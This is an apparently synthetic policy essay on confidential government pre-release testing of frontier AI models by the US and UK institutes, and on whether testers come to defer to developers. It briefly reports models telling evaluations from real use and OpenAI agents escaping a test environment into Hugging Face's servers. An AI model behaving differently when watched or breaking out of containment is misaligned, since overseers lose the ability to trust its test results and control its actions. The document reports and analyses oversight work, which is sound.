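# Confidential government testing of AI models before release, and the risk that testers defer to those they test

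## Confidential access, cleared overseers and the meaning of capture

In pre-deployment testing, outsiders test an AI model before its developer releases it. The United States and Britain each have a government institute that does this for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The American institute, a small unit of the Commerce Department, began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. The British one is the AI Security Institute (AISI), a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. Developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly take part voluntarily and under confidential terms.

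Legislators who supervise intelligence agencies have long been in a similar position to government testers of AI models. They learn about secret programmes largely from the agencies that run them, and they are not allowed to discuss most of what they learn in public. In both cases, an overseer that needs the goodwill of the body it oversees may come to defer to it. Scholars of regulation call this deference capture when it lasts.

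### What happens in a test

A joint American and British exercise on OpenAI's o1 model shows the steps in pre-release testing. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) had access to a version of o1 for a limited period before its public release, and each ran its own tests of the model's abilities in biology, cyber operations, and software and AI development. Staff began with a "development set" of tasks and read the results by hand, looking for faults in their own set-up that might make the model seem weaker than it was. They adjusted their prompts and software, ran the full set of tests, fixed the remaining bugs, ran everything again, and then wrote a report. OpenAI saw the initial findings before the release.

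For the cyber tests, the institutes built agents, software that lets a model type commands into a sealed-off virtual computer, read the output and try again. The American team gave o1 ten attempts at each of 40 challenges from public hacking competitions. It solved 45% of them at least once, against 35% for the best comparison model. The British team set 47 challenges, most of them its own private ones. o1 trailed the best comparison model, 79% to 90%, on tasks suited to a technical non-expert, and tied with it at 46% on tasks one grade harder. Two competent teams ranked the same model differently, which is a fair argument for having more than one team test it.

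The institutes warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that any model was safe or fit for release. The version they tested lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public one and had trouble using tools. The institutes thought a longer test with more resources would give clearer conclusions.

Measuring dangerous abilities is one kind of test. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes others. Propensity tests look for deception or sabotage that nobody asked for. In safeguard tests, experts try to get past the model's refusals. "Uplift" studies measure how much a model helps a person do harm.

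What a tester can find depends on how much access they have to the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three levels. With black-box access, the tester sends questions through an interface and reads the model's answers, and sometimes its written reasoning. Grey-box access also shows some of the model's workings, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word, and may let the tester train the model further on data they choose. White-box access shows all of the model's internal activity, which can reveal dangerous abilities that questioning misses.

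Whether testers can study a model without its safeguards matters as much as the depth of their access. A model that refuses to help with a pathogen may lack the ability or may only have been trained to refuse, and a tester cannot tell which while the refusals are in place. Developers therefore sometimes supply a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the UK institute received such versions that year, along with unreleased prototypes of the company's safeguards. In the July 2026 cyber tests described in AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran models with the developers' misuse filters switched off, which it could do as a "trusted testing partner".

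Testers usually have little time with a model before its release. Charnock and colleagues report that the UK institute and the private evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. They argue that testers with three weeks or less can often find only the obvious faults. CyberScoop reported that a White House executive order sets up a voluntary framework for developers to share models with the government up to 30 days before release, which could allow testing periods closer to the European figure. But access still depends on the developer's discretion, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), and has only rarely begun more than a few weeks before launch.

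Developers do have a legitimate reason to be cautious about granting access. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a tester with grey-box access could work out a model's size and design from its word probabilities, and Hurel and colleagues list model theft among seven security risks. Google supported the work by Hurel and colleagues, which covers private evaluators but not government regulators. Limited access alone is therefore weak evidence that a developer has something to hide.

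### What a cleared overseer does instead

A cleared overseer is a legislator, official or appointee who may see classified information in order to supervise an intelligence agency. Overseers hear briefings, read documents and question officials, but they do not test surveillance programmes themselves. For the most sensitive programmes, officials may give a restricted briefing to only a few named legislators, who are not allowed to share what they hear with colleagues, staff or outside experts.

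The main difference between the two jobs is that a tester can run the model, and so can check whether it is harmless by giving it a harmful task and observing what it does. In most countries, an overseer who suspects that a programme intercepts citizens' phone calls can only ask the agency that runs it. The overseer must also know that the programme exists before asking about it.

Testers have an advantage over legislators in judging the model itself. They are hardly better placed to know how the developer trained it, what the developer's own tests found or whether the released version will match the one tested. On these questions, testers must take the developer's word or do without the information. Charnock and colleagues describe the information that evaluators receive as limited and often unverifiable.

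### Who can lift the secrecy

Three sets of rules, each with a different origin, limit what testers and overseers can disclose. The first comes from contracts. Nondisclosure terms limit what a tester may reveal and to whom, but they bind only those who agree to them. A memorandum of understanding, a written agreement to cooperate, usually creates no duty that a court would enforce. But the developer has little need for a court, because it can withhold its next model from a tester that breaks the terms.

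Trade-secret law binds officials whether or not they have signed a confidentiality agreement. In the United States, the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's confidential business information without legal authority. The penalties are dismissal and up to a year in prison. Classification protects the government's secrets rather than a company's, and disclosing classified information carries heavier penalties, up to ten years in prison under some American provisions and up to two under Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989.

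Who can lift the restriction matters most in practice. A developer can release a tester from a contract and can consent to the publication of its own trade secrets. Classified material stays secret until the government decides otherwise, so an intelligence overseer who wants to warn the public normally needs consent from the same executive branch whose agencies they are scrutinizing. A finding that a model helps with a biological weapon might fall under all three sets of rules.

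Some of the secrecy comes from government rather than developers. The White House finished its voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

### What capture means

The economist George Stigler started the modern theory of capture with a 1971 article arguing that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and have it run for their own benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, credit him with debunking the idea that regulation arises solely to correct market failures for the public good. They also note that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture". Stigler overstated his case, since general interests sometimes beat special ones. A ProMarket essay published fifty years later lists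 overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses.

Later writers have defined capture both more broadly and more narrowly. Ernesto Dal Bó, quoted in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), defines it as any process through which special interests affect what the state does, which includes a good deal of ordinary lobbying. The volume containing law professor James Kwak's chapter on banking, *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), uses a much narrower definition, under which the intent and action of the industry must turn regulation away from the public interest consistently or repeatedly. Kwak doubts that anyone could prove this even about the deregulation that preceded the 2008 crash, because a bad outcome does not prove a bad policy and many of the banks' positions were arguable at the time.

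Neither definition quite fits a tester, who makes no rules, or a legislator on an intelligence committee, who oversees no industry. Capture can be defined to cover both, as a lasting tilt in an overseer's judgement or conduct towards the interests of the body it oversees. Deference is a single act of accepting that body's account, or softening a finding, when the evidence would support a challenge. Both are likely in AI, where *Law Proofing the Future* points to rapid innovation, the gap between what companies and regulators know, and the concentration of resources in a few firms.

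The words "where the evidence would support a challenge" matter most, since a mild report may simply mean that the model is safe. AISI tested two Anthropic models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, for a tendency to sabotage safety research, and neither attempted it spontaneously. AISI also reported that the models could tell its tests from real use when prompted, so their good behaviour might not carry over to real use. A deferential tester would have had good reason to omit that caveat.

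Telling capture from justified agreement means asking whether a tester who had the same results but did not depend on the developer would have written the same report. Confidential terms make this comparison hard, because outsiders seldom see the results. Outsiders can still look at the overseer's conduct over many cases and at how its drafts changed.

### Four routes to capture

The simplest route to capture is fear of losing access. An overseer with no right to the next model or document may go easy on the developer to get it. Anthropic declined to submit Mythos 5.1 to the UK institute before launching it on 1 September 2026, though it gave similar American organisations access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which cited the Financial Times. This does not show that Anthropic was punishing the institute for anything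 it had written. Washington had temporarily restricted foreign access to two earlier Anthropic models in June, which may explain the refusal. Better evidence of fear would be a draft that grew milder after the developer complained, without any new data, or gentler treatment of companies whose next model the tester needs than of companies whose models anyone can download. Even then, a draft may have been softened for good reason, because the developer caught a mistake or asked the testers to cut a detail that would help an attacker.

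An overseer that depends on a firm for information can come to defer to it without fearing it. Kwak cites the legal scholar Nicholas Bagley, who observed that an agency acting in good faith may rely on what firms tell it and lack the means to review it sceptically. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, considers such dependence necessary in finance and finds it hard to say objectively whether the resulting relationships are essential or corrupting. The signs of deference are conclusions that rest on claims the overseer never tried to check, and mistakes that keep favouring the same side. METR, a non-profit evaluator, received an attestation from OpenAI that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. An evaluator can honestly report such an assurance as the company's, but would be deferring if it presented the assurance as a finding. Reliance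 on developers has a strong innocent explanation, because they usually know most about their own models and much of what they tell testers will be true.

A third route is shared identity, which is central to what Kwak calls cultural capture. Kwak argues that regulators more readily adopt the views of people they see as members of their own group, as higher in status or as part of their social circle. In the experiments behind this idea, people sorted into groups on trivial grounds gave more money to members of their own group and trusted them more. Swiss officers in training, randomly assigned to platoons, also trusted members of their own platoon more than others. Kwak also describes a 2010 visit to a large financial institution by staff setting up a new consumer protection agency. An executive from the institution mistook an official from its existing regulator for one of the visitors and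 introduced himself. The official replied, "No, I'm one of you."

An overseer has taken on such an identity if it discounts a criticism from outsiders but accepts the same criticism, on the same evidence, from insiders. Frequent contact is much weaker evidence. OpenAI describes roughly weekly meetings with the UK institute between May and August 2025. Such regular contact might create sympathy, but over the same months the institute produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. People with the same training may also agree because the facts are plain. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, fully concedes that capture of this kind is hard to prove, because regulatory decisions always have more causes than are needed to explain them.

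Moves from regulator to industry can be counted, but a count alone cannot show whether regulators were influenced by hopes of a later job or by a shared identity with the industry. Between 2009 and the middle of 2010, 148 former employees of American financial regulators registered as lobbyists. Kwak sets aside the financial motive and cites the figure as evidence for shared identity, on the grounds that regulators and lobbyists are the same people at different points in their careers. Separating the two influences in AI testing would require comparing how lenient testers were. Ambition would be a plausible explanation if those who later joined a developer had been more lenient towards it than colleagues who stayed, and more lenient towards it than towards its rivals. However, few people can test a frontier model well, and developers will want to hire them for their skill, so a tester hoping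 for a job might do better by finding a serious flaw than by missing one.

### Direction from the overseer's own government

An overseer may also stay silent because its own government wants it to, which is different from capture by the body it oversees. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff at the US institute had been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, 2026). The institute had also stopped publishing its research. From outside, this silence could look exactly like deference to developers, and some critics feared a combination of the two, in which officials muted findings for the industry's sake.

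The two faults need different remedies, however. A statutory right to test models would free the institute from needing the developers' consent, but it would not address the White House's influence. Telling the faults apart requires knowing who gave the instruction and whether it would have stood had the developers objected. Little is public, but OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the institute more money and support, which does not fit a simple account of an industry silencing its tester. A developer might, however, welcome more funding for a tester with which it already has a good relationship.

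## The US institute's agreements with AI developers, 2024 to 2026

### Two memoranda with unpublished terms

The US institute signed its first agreements with developers when it was less than a year old. On 29 August 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses the institute, announced separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive each company's major new models before and after public release and work with both companies on ways to measure and reduce risks. It also planned to work closely with the British institute to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

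The announcement did not include the memoranda. Outsiders could not learn from it how long before a model's release the institute would get access, whether it would get versions without safeguards, or whether a company could demand changes to a report. The institute and each company had settled these matters privately. Neither company had to sign, and NIST presented the agreements as building on voluntary commitments that developers had made to the Biden administration.

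Joint tests with the British institute followed within months and give some idea of what the memoranda allowed. OpenAI saw the first findings on o1 before the model's release, but the institutes still published some unflattering scores and their warning against treating the results as a sign of safety. A developer with full control over the text would probably have cut that warning. It remains unknown whether OpenAI had any right to remove passages.

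### Renegotiation and the agreements of May 2026

The Trump administration kept the institute but changed its role. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, designated it industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and research on commercial AI, according to Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order* (2026). The institute continued testing models and published an evaluation of one from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, though many had expected it to shift from AI safety to speeding up AI development.

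NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the institute's current mandate. The institute makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of national security risks, concentrating on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. It also represents the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. The institute therefore examines companies whose commercial interests it must also defend, which could lead to mild reports on American models even if no developer had ever pressured its staff.

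On 5 May 2026 the institute announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that they provided for government evaluations before release, assessments afterwards and related research. A spokesperson said the 2024 partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic continued under updated memoranda, which the parties had renegotiated to reflect Lutnick's directives and Trump's AI action plan. The companies' requests in return are not public. *US to evaluate upcoming models* reported that the administration again gave no details of the agreements, and that an interagency group called Testing Risks of AI for National Security would evaluate the models under the institute's supervision.

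Within days the institute deleted the announcement from its website. Gold reported for CNN in *‘It feels like early COVID’* that the White House had asked for the deletion because the announcement would conflict with an executive order Trump planned to sign. The White House also told the institute to stop communicating with the public and kept it out of meetings between agencies.

No published account suggests that a developer asked for any of this. The agreements seem to have survived, since the institute kept testing. But they had been between the institute and the developers, and now a third party controlled what the public could learn about them.

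### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It gives the work on frontier models to the Treasury, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects signals intelligence. They had 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a classified way of measuring models and a voluntary framework for giving the government access to them.

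Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* pointed out that the order does not mention the institute. The institute's parent, NIST, has a small role, because the three agencies must consult the commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director. Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of the security company HackerOne and a former Obama administration lawyer, told Axios that people would ask whether the White House was shrinking the institute's role or only redefining it.

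The classified part is a "benchmarking process" that assesses the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes that determination after consulting other officials. The order mentions no threshold for biological or chemical risks, two of the three dangers the institute focuses on. On a plain reading, a model that could help someone grow a pathogen but was poor at hacking might fall outside the framework.

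A developer's consent would not be enough to make a score public, because the process is classified. The agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

Under the voluntary framework, a developer may ask the government whether a model under development counts as a covered frontier model. The developer may also give the government access to a covered model before other organisations receive it, and may work with the government to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who will get the model early to strengthen their defences.

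The order makes the government's access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. All of these protect the developer or the model from the testers. The order does not specify who decides what is appropriate or whether testers may consult outside experts. It also contains no duty to publish anything, so an agency and a developer could agree to keep every finding secret and still comply.

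Under the order, the government gets access to developers' models for up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners". Many reports get this wrong. Axios counted the 30 days back from public release, and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* counted them back from "wider release". If a developer plans to give a model to the security teams of banks and hospitals on 1 March and to the public on 1 April, the order would let the government's access begin on 30 January. Counting back from public release, access could begin only on 2 March, a day after the partners received the model.

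The words "up to" also make 30 days a maximum, so a developer could comply by handing over a model the evening before its partners received it. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days.

Under two further clauses, the order's section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models, and the order creates no right enforceable in court against the government. Testing under the order therefore legally depends on developers' consent, as it did under the 2024 memoranda.

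### The instruction to stop publishing

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told the institute to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies put the order into effect. According to Gizmodo's summary, the instruction came as concern grew that people could misuse models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The institute would continue to test models and share results inside the government. Some officials thought the order had given a new group work that the institute was already doing, which may explain why the White House had not wanted the May agreements publicized.

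Worry about misuse is a fair reason for caution, since a report explaining how a tester got past a model's refusals would help an attacker, but it is a weaker reason for publishing nothing. The o1 report gave scores and described faults in the testing without supplying a method of attack, and an editor could have cut any details that would have helped an attacker.

The halt was also less complete than it appears in some later accounts. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, released its GLM-5.2 model on 16 June, and NIST's website lists an assessment of it by the institute. The institute could therefore still publish about at least one Chinese model that anyone could download, while its reports on American models stayed inside the government. The reported instruction came from the White House, and OpenAI had called for a stronger institute only the week before, so this difference may not have been deference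 to American developers, though it could look like it.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected in a letter of 26 June to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He asked them to allow publication "to the extent possible", arguing that open findings help later researchers and steer businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. He cited two examples of the institute's published work, evaluations of DeepSeek models from September 2025 and May 2026. Budd accepted that the NSA's expertise was needed and wanted the agency and the institute to work together. He also read the order as letting the NSA director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers, although its wording may let the director decide only which models are covered.

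### Whether the tests affected the Mythos and Fable decisions

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release Mythos publicly because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. It gave a limited group of organisations access, and in June it released a public version, Fable, with additional guardrails. On 12 June the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls within the Commerce Department, sent the company a directive about Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

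Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), a non-profit group's filing in a lawsuit against the government, gives the fullest dated account of what followed. Within ninety minutes Anthropic had suspended access to both models worldwide. The bureau relied on a power that, according to the complaint, nobody had used before to control access to an AI model. Mythos 5 came back first for a limited set of "trusted partners" whom government agencies had chosen and whose names remain secret. On 30 June the bureau lifted the controls on both models.

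Officials were concerned that users could get around the models' guardrails. Pre-release testers can investigate this, and the institute had apparently done so. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July analysis by the AI policy news outlet Transformer, reported that the institute seemed to have tested the model only days before it went offline. Chris Fall, then the institute's director, had reportedly been briefed on the model's capabilities.

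Transformer nevertheless concluded that the evaluations had little influence on the outcome. It described a contest between people with access to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, the former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. Politico did not name Fall among the officials who took part in the first discussions. He held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday. Bessent and Wiles then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Transformer described the institute's role in the administration's delay and later approval of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as similarly marginal.

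This is probably right about who made the decision, but it doesn't settle whether the tests influenced it. If the institute found a way past the guardrails shortly before 12 June, its finding could have prompted the directive even though Fall had no vote on it. If the institute found the guardrails sound, the administration acted against its own tester's evidence, which would fit Anthropic's complaint that the action was overblown and lacked a basis in technical facts. The institute published no results, so outsiders cannot tell which account is correct.

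Transformer also looked at the documents that developers publish about a new model's risks. Those for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found but none that the American institute found. This suggests that the British institute's work reached the developers in a more useful form. The evidence is indirect, however, because developers write these documents themselves, and an institute ordered to keep quiet may have shared its findings privately.

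The episode also raises doubts about how voluntary the new framework was, because developers who discussed it that summer knew what could happen to a company that displeased the government. Ten days after the president signed an order that disclaimed any licensing requirement, a different arm of the Commerce Department cut off users' access to two models in an hour and a half. Around the same time, the White House asked OpenAI to give its most advanced model only to partners the government had approved. OpenAI objected that this approach was unsustainable, but Protect Democracy believes the company privately negotiated a similar agreement.

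The bureau could stop a release without having tested the model, while the institute had access to models but could only make recommendations. A developer has little reason to pressure testers whose findings do not decide whether its model reaches the market, and far more reason to seek favor with the officials who do decide.

### The framework that the government finished and withheld

On 3 August an unnamed White House official told reporters that the voluntary framework was complete. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or when companies would begin to use the framework. The complaint alleges that the official acknowledged the framework was unclassified but said this did not mean the administration would "broadcast them to everyone", and that the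 government had shared it with selected AI companies. Later that month, CNN found confusion even inside some of those companies about which types of model the government would review.

Protect Democracy had already asked for the framework, the names of participants, the terms on which they took part and the legal authority for the programme. It sent the requests to four agencies on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for federal records. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse the order had called for, where government and companies share information about software vulnerabilities. The group did not ask for the classified benchmarks or thresholds.

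Cairncross's office said it would need more than 20 days to answer the request because it had limited resources for the search. The Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security missed the legal ten-day deadline for responding to the request for faster handling. The Office of Science and Technology Policy told Protect Democracy to deliver its request by other means. On 1 September the group sued all four agencies.

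Protect Democracy argues that because developers release new frontier models every few weeks or months, the government may apply the secret rules several times before an ordinary records case ends. It also compares the government with the industry being tested. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within about six weeks, OpenAI had published a 37-page technical report on the failure, and the independent evaluators METR and Redwood Research had published their own analysis. Outside evaluators still could not know whether the government's framework tests for that kind of escape. The complaint is one side's pleading, and it makes several claims about private agreements on "information and belief", but no one disputes that the framework is not public.

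Protect Democracy argues more broadly in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) that the executive branch is choosing which companies may release products, and who may use them, without any legal authority. The order's text partly supports the opposing view, because it makes the framework voluntary, and a voluntary framework needs less legal authority than a licensing scheme. How much less depends on what happens to a developer that stays out, which the unpublished document might specify.

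By mid-September the government had sent a first set of 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four categories of record, beginning with the text of the framework. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the two sides had reached an agreement in September, but the government then declined to produce the key documents.

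Cairncross's office refused to release the records in a letter of 30 October. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the letter and the accompanying index, which lists each withheld record and the legal ground for withholding it. The government withheld 30 records, 60 pages in all, and maintained that it could not reasonably separate out and release any part of them. One is a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".

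The government cited three of the Act's exemptions for that document. Exemption 1 covers classified records, Exemption 3 covers records that another statute protects, and Exemption 5 covers privileged communications within or between agencies. Exemption 1 is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August that the framework was unclassified, unless all or part of it was classified later. Exemption 5 seems at odds with the allegation that the government had already shown the framework to companies.

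The government did not cite Exemption 4, which covers companies' trade secrets and confidential commercial information, to withhold the rules of its own programme. Developers' secrets are the usual reason for confidentiality in pre-deployment testing, and they may well explain the secrecy of other records or the statute that the government invoked under Exemption 3. But on this evidence, the secrecy around the framework looks mainly like the government's choice.

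### Questions from Congress

In August, members of Congress began to question why the institute had stopped releasing reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. That month, Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wrote to Lutnick about the institute's lack of a permanent director. In October, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the administration to test models more rigorously for security threats and for attempts to escape closed testing environments (Johnson 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*).

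Members of both parties wrote these letters, which is some evidence that the concern goes beyond ordinary opposition to a president. However, a letter from an individual member cannot compel an answer. The institute's duties rest on executive decisions that a new secretary or president could change, though bills before Congress would write those duties into law.

### Money, staff and four days with a director

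The institute has about 30 staff, and reports of its budget differ in what they count. The November Associated Press report, carried by ABC News, put its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer counted about $15 million for 2026, because it included half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. It found that the British institute had almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million.

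The US institute's funding is far too small by outside estimates. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, called the institute "chronically underfunded". IFP, another think tank, estimated that a larger programme of testing, monitoring and standards work would cost up to $84 million, including computing power and contractors. The bill closest to passing in July would have raised the institute's funding to only $20 million.

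The institute's small budget may limit its independence as well as its output. Five large companies have agreements with the institute, and some release models every few weeks or months. A team of 30 that also assesses Chinese systems and writes guidelines cannot build its own test for every claim a developer makes, so it has to accept more of them on trust. This reliance on developers' information may lead to deference, whatever the staff intend. However, Transformer reported that the institute is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Its head of AI safety in July was Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI.

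Changes of director have also weakened the institute. In April 2026 it hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director, and the White House removed him after four days. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Earlier in the year Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to lift restrictions on the military's use of its models in autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Fall took over from Burns and resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since also served as the institute's acting director.

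It is reasonable to object to putting a developer's former employee in charge of testing that developer. Burns might have gone easy on old colleagues, or appeared to. But if the administration removed him because of its quarrel with Anthropic, the next director would have learned that the job depended on the White House's view of particular companies. That director would then have reason to avoid findings that conflicted with that view, whether favourable or unfavourable to the company, even without any contact with a developer.

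### Reporting to the White House

In the autumn the administration centred its handling of AI on the White House. On 29 September Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026), which is why the institute has its present name. The administration presented an accord with the industry the same day. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president, JD Vance, praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", but his administration has not explained how it will check that they do it.

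A few days later Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" that also includes Vance and Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Clayton is to coordinate the government's efforts to keep the United States in the lead.

On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three of the institute's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the institute's leaders closer to White House decision-making on AI. The Associated Press's account in November suggests that the arrangement was still informal. It is not known whether the arrangement has any written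 terms, and NIST still lists the institute among its units.

According to the Reuters story, a senior Commerce Department official told The Information that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage the institute jointly with him six months before, which would have been around April. If so, Cairncross was already helping to run the institute when the White House had its announcement deleted in May and when he helped to halt its reports in June. Those would then be instructions from a manager rather than interference by an outsider. The claim comes from one unnamed official, whose department might prefer to describe a loss of control as an invitation.

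Some people argue that the move could give the institute more prominence, and perhaps more money, by bringing its staff closer to the president. The Mythos episode strengthens this argument. In June the institute had apparently tested the model in dispute, but its results seem to have had little influence on the officials who made the decision. Institute leaders who work beside those officials would have a better chance of showing them a finding in time.

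Some in the administration want to route testing through the NSA, CNN reported, while others say that only the institute has the right staff and that the NSA's rules on sensitive information would hinder the work. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, considers the institute essential for tests that only a government can do properly, such as checking whether a model knows classified information and might leak it. Much of the industry also wants the institute to remain its main contact. Developers may value its competence, but they may also be more comfortable with a small unit that has no legal powers than with an intelligence agency.

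Being closer to power would not restore the institute's ability to speak in public, and could make it harder to do so. Cairncross helped to stop the reports, and on 1 October he warned against overregulation and urged deeper collaboration with industry, according to *National cyber director* (Starks, 2026). A tester who reports to him can tell him privately that a model is dangerous, but has no independent route to Congress or the public if he does not listen. The critics in the Associated Press report offered no example of a muted finding, but outsiders would find it difficult to detect one because the American reports are unpublished.

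## The UK institute's testing by consent, 2023 to 2026

The UK institute has never had the power to demand access to a model. It has tested frontier models since early 2024 with developers' consent, given first in pledges at an international summit and later in agreements with individual companies. Under these arrangements, it has published findings that embarrassed developers and one report that embarrassed the institute itself. But in September 2026, the White House asked two American developers to withhold their new models from British testers, and at least one seems to have complied.

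### The Bletchley pledges

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research. That November he hosted the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park, and launched the AI Safety Institute (AISI) there. A few months later AISI said that the companies at Bletchley had agreed that governments should test their models before release, and that it was "putting that into practice".

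The agreement was political and not legally binding. It set no deadline for developers to hand over models and no penalty for failing to do so. The government also had not designed the institute to enforce anything. The institute's founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, gave it the tasks of informing policy and supplying technical tools for governance and regulation.

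The institute had about two dozen researchers when it promised, in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, to assess new models before and after deployment. By February 2024 it had begun testing models before release. Politico then reported that some developers had not given it their models in time, and a House of Commons committee raised the matter in May, according to Computer Weekly. In a statement carried by Wired-Gov, the committee's chair, Greg Clark, called on the next government to name any developer that did not submit its models for testing.

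Politico's report and the institute's claim to have started testing could both be true. The institute wrote only of models "from leading AI companies", so it might have been testing one company's models while others withheld theirs. Outsiders could not tell which developers had kept the promise. The institute could have told them by naming the companies that had not, but it relied entirely on goodwill, and it would have been awkward to shame a company and then ask it for a model a few months later.

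### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, Google and 15 other companies made a fuller set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to explain what part, if any, outsiders such as governments play in the assessment. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, calling it experimental, and about three weeks later published its model card, which describes the model and how it performed in tests.

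In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, organised the letter. Time magazine reported that Google had given the institute access only after the public release. The signatories wanted Google to count a model as deployed once the public could use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to state which government bodies had tested each model and when.

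Google replied that it was honouring its commitments, including those made in Seoul. It said that outside testers such as the institute carried out rigorous safety checks on its models, including Gemini 2.5.

That reply dealt with whether the institute had tested the model, but the letter was mainly about the timing of the test. A test after release can still lead to repairs, but it comes too late to inform the decision to release. Google had a reasonable defence under the Seoul text, since the words "if at all" leave a developer free to involve no government. Its defence was weaker under the Bletchley agreement, which was specifically about testing before release, and calling a model experimental does not make it less available to someone who wants to misuse it.

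The institute does not seem to have complained in public, leaving parliamentarians and a campaign group to complain on its behalf. Its silence is only weak evidence of deference, because civil servants rarely criticise a company they work with.

### What the memoranda cover

The government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. The first two memoranda mostly cover the use of AI in public services and the economy, and describe cooperation with the institute in general terms.

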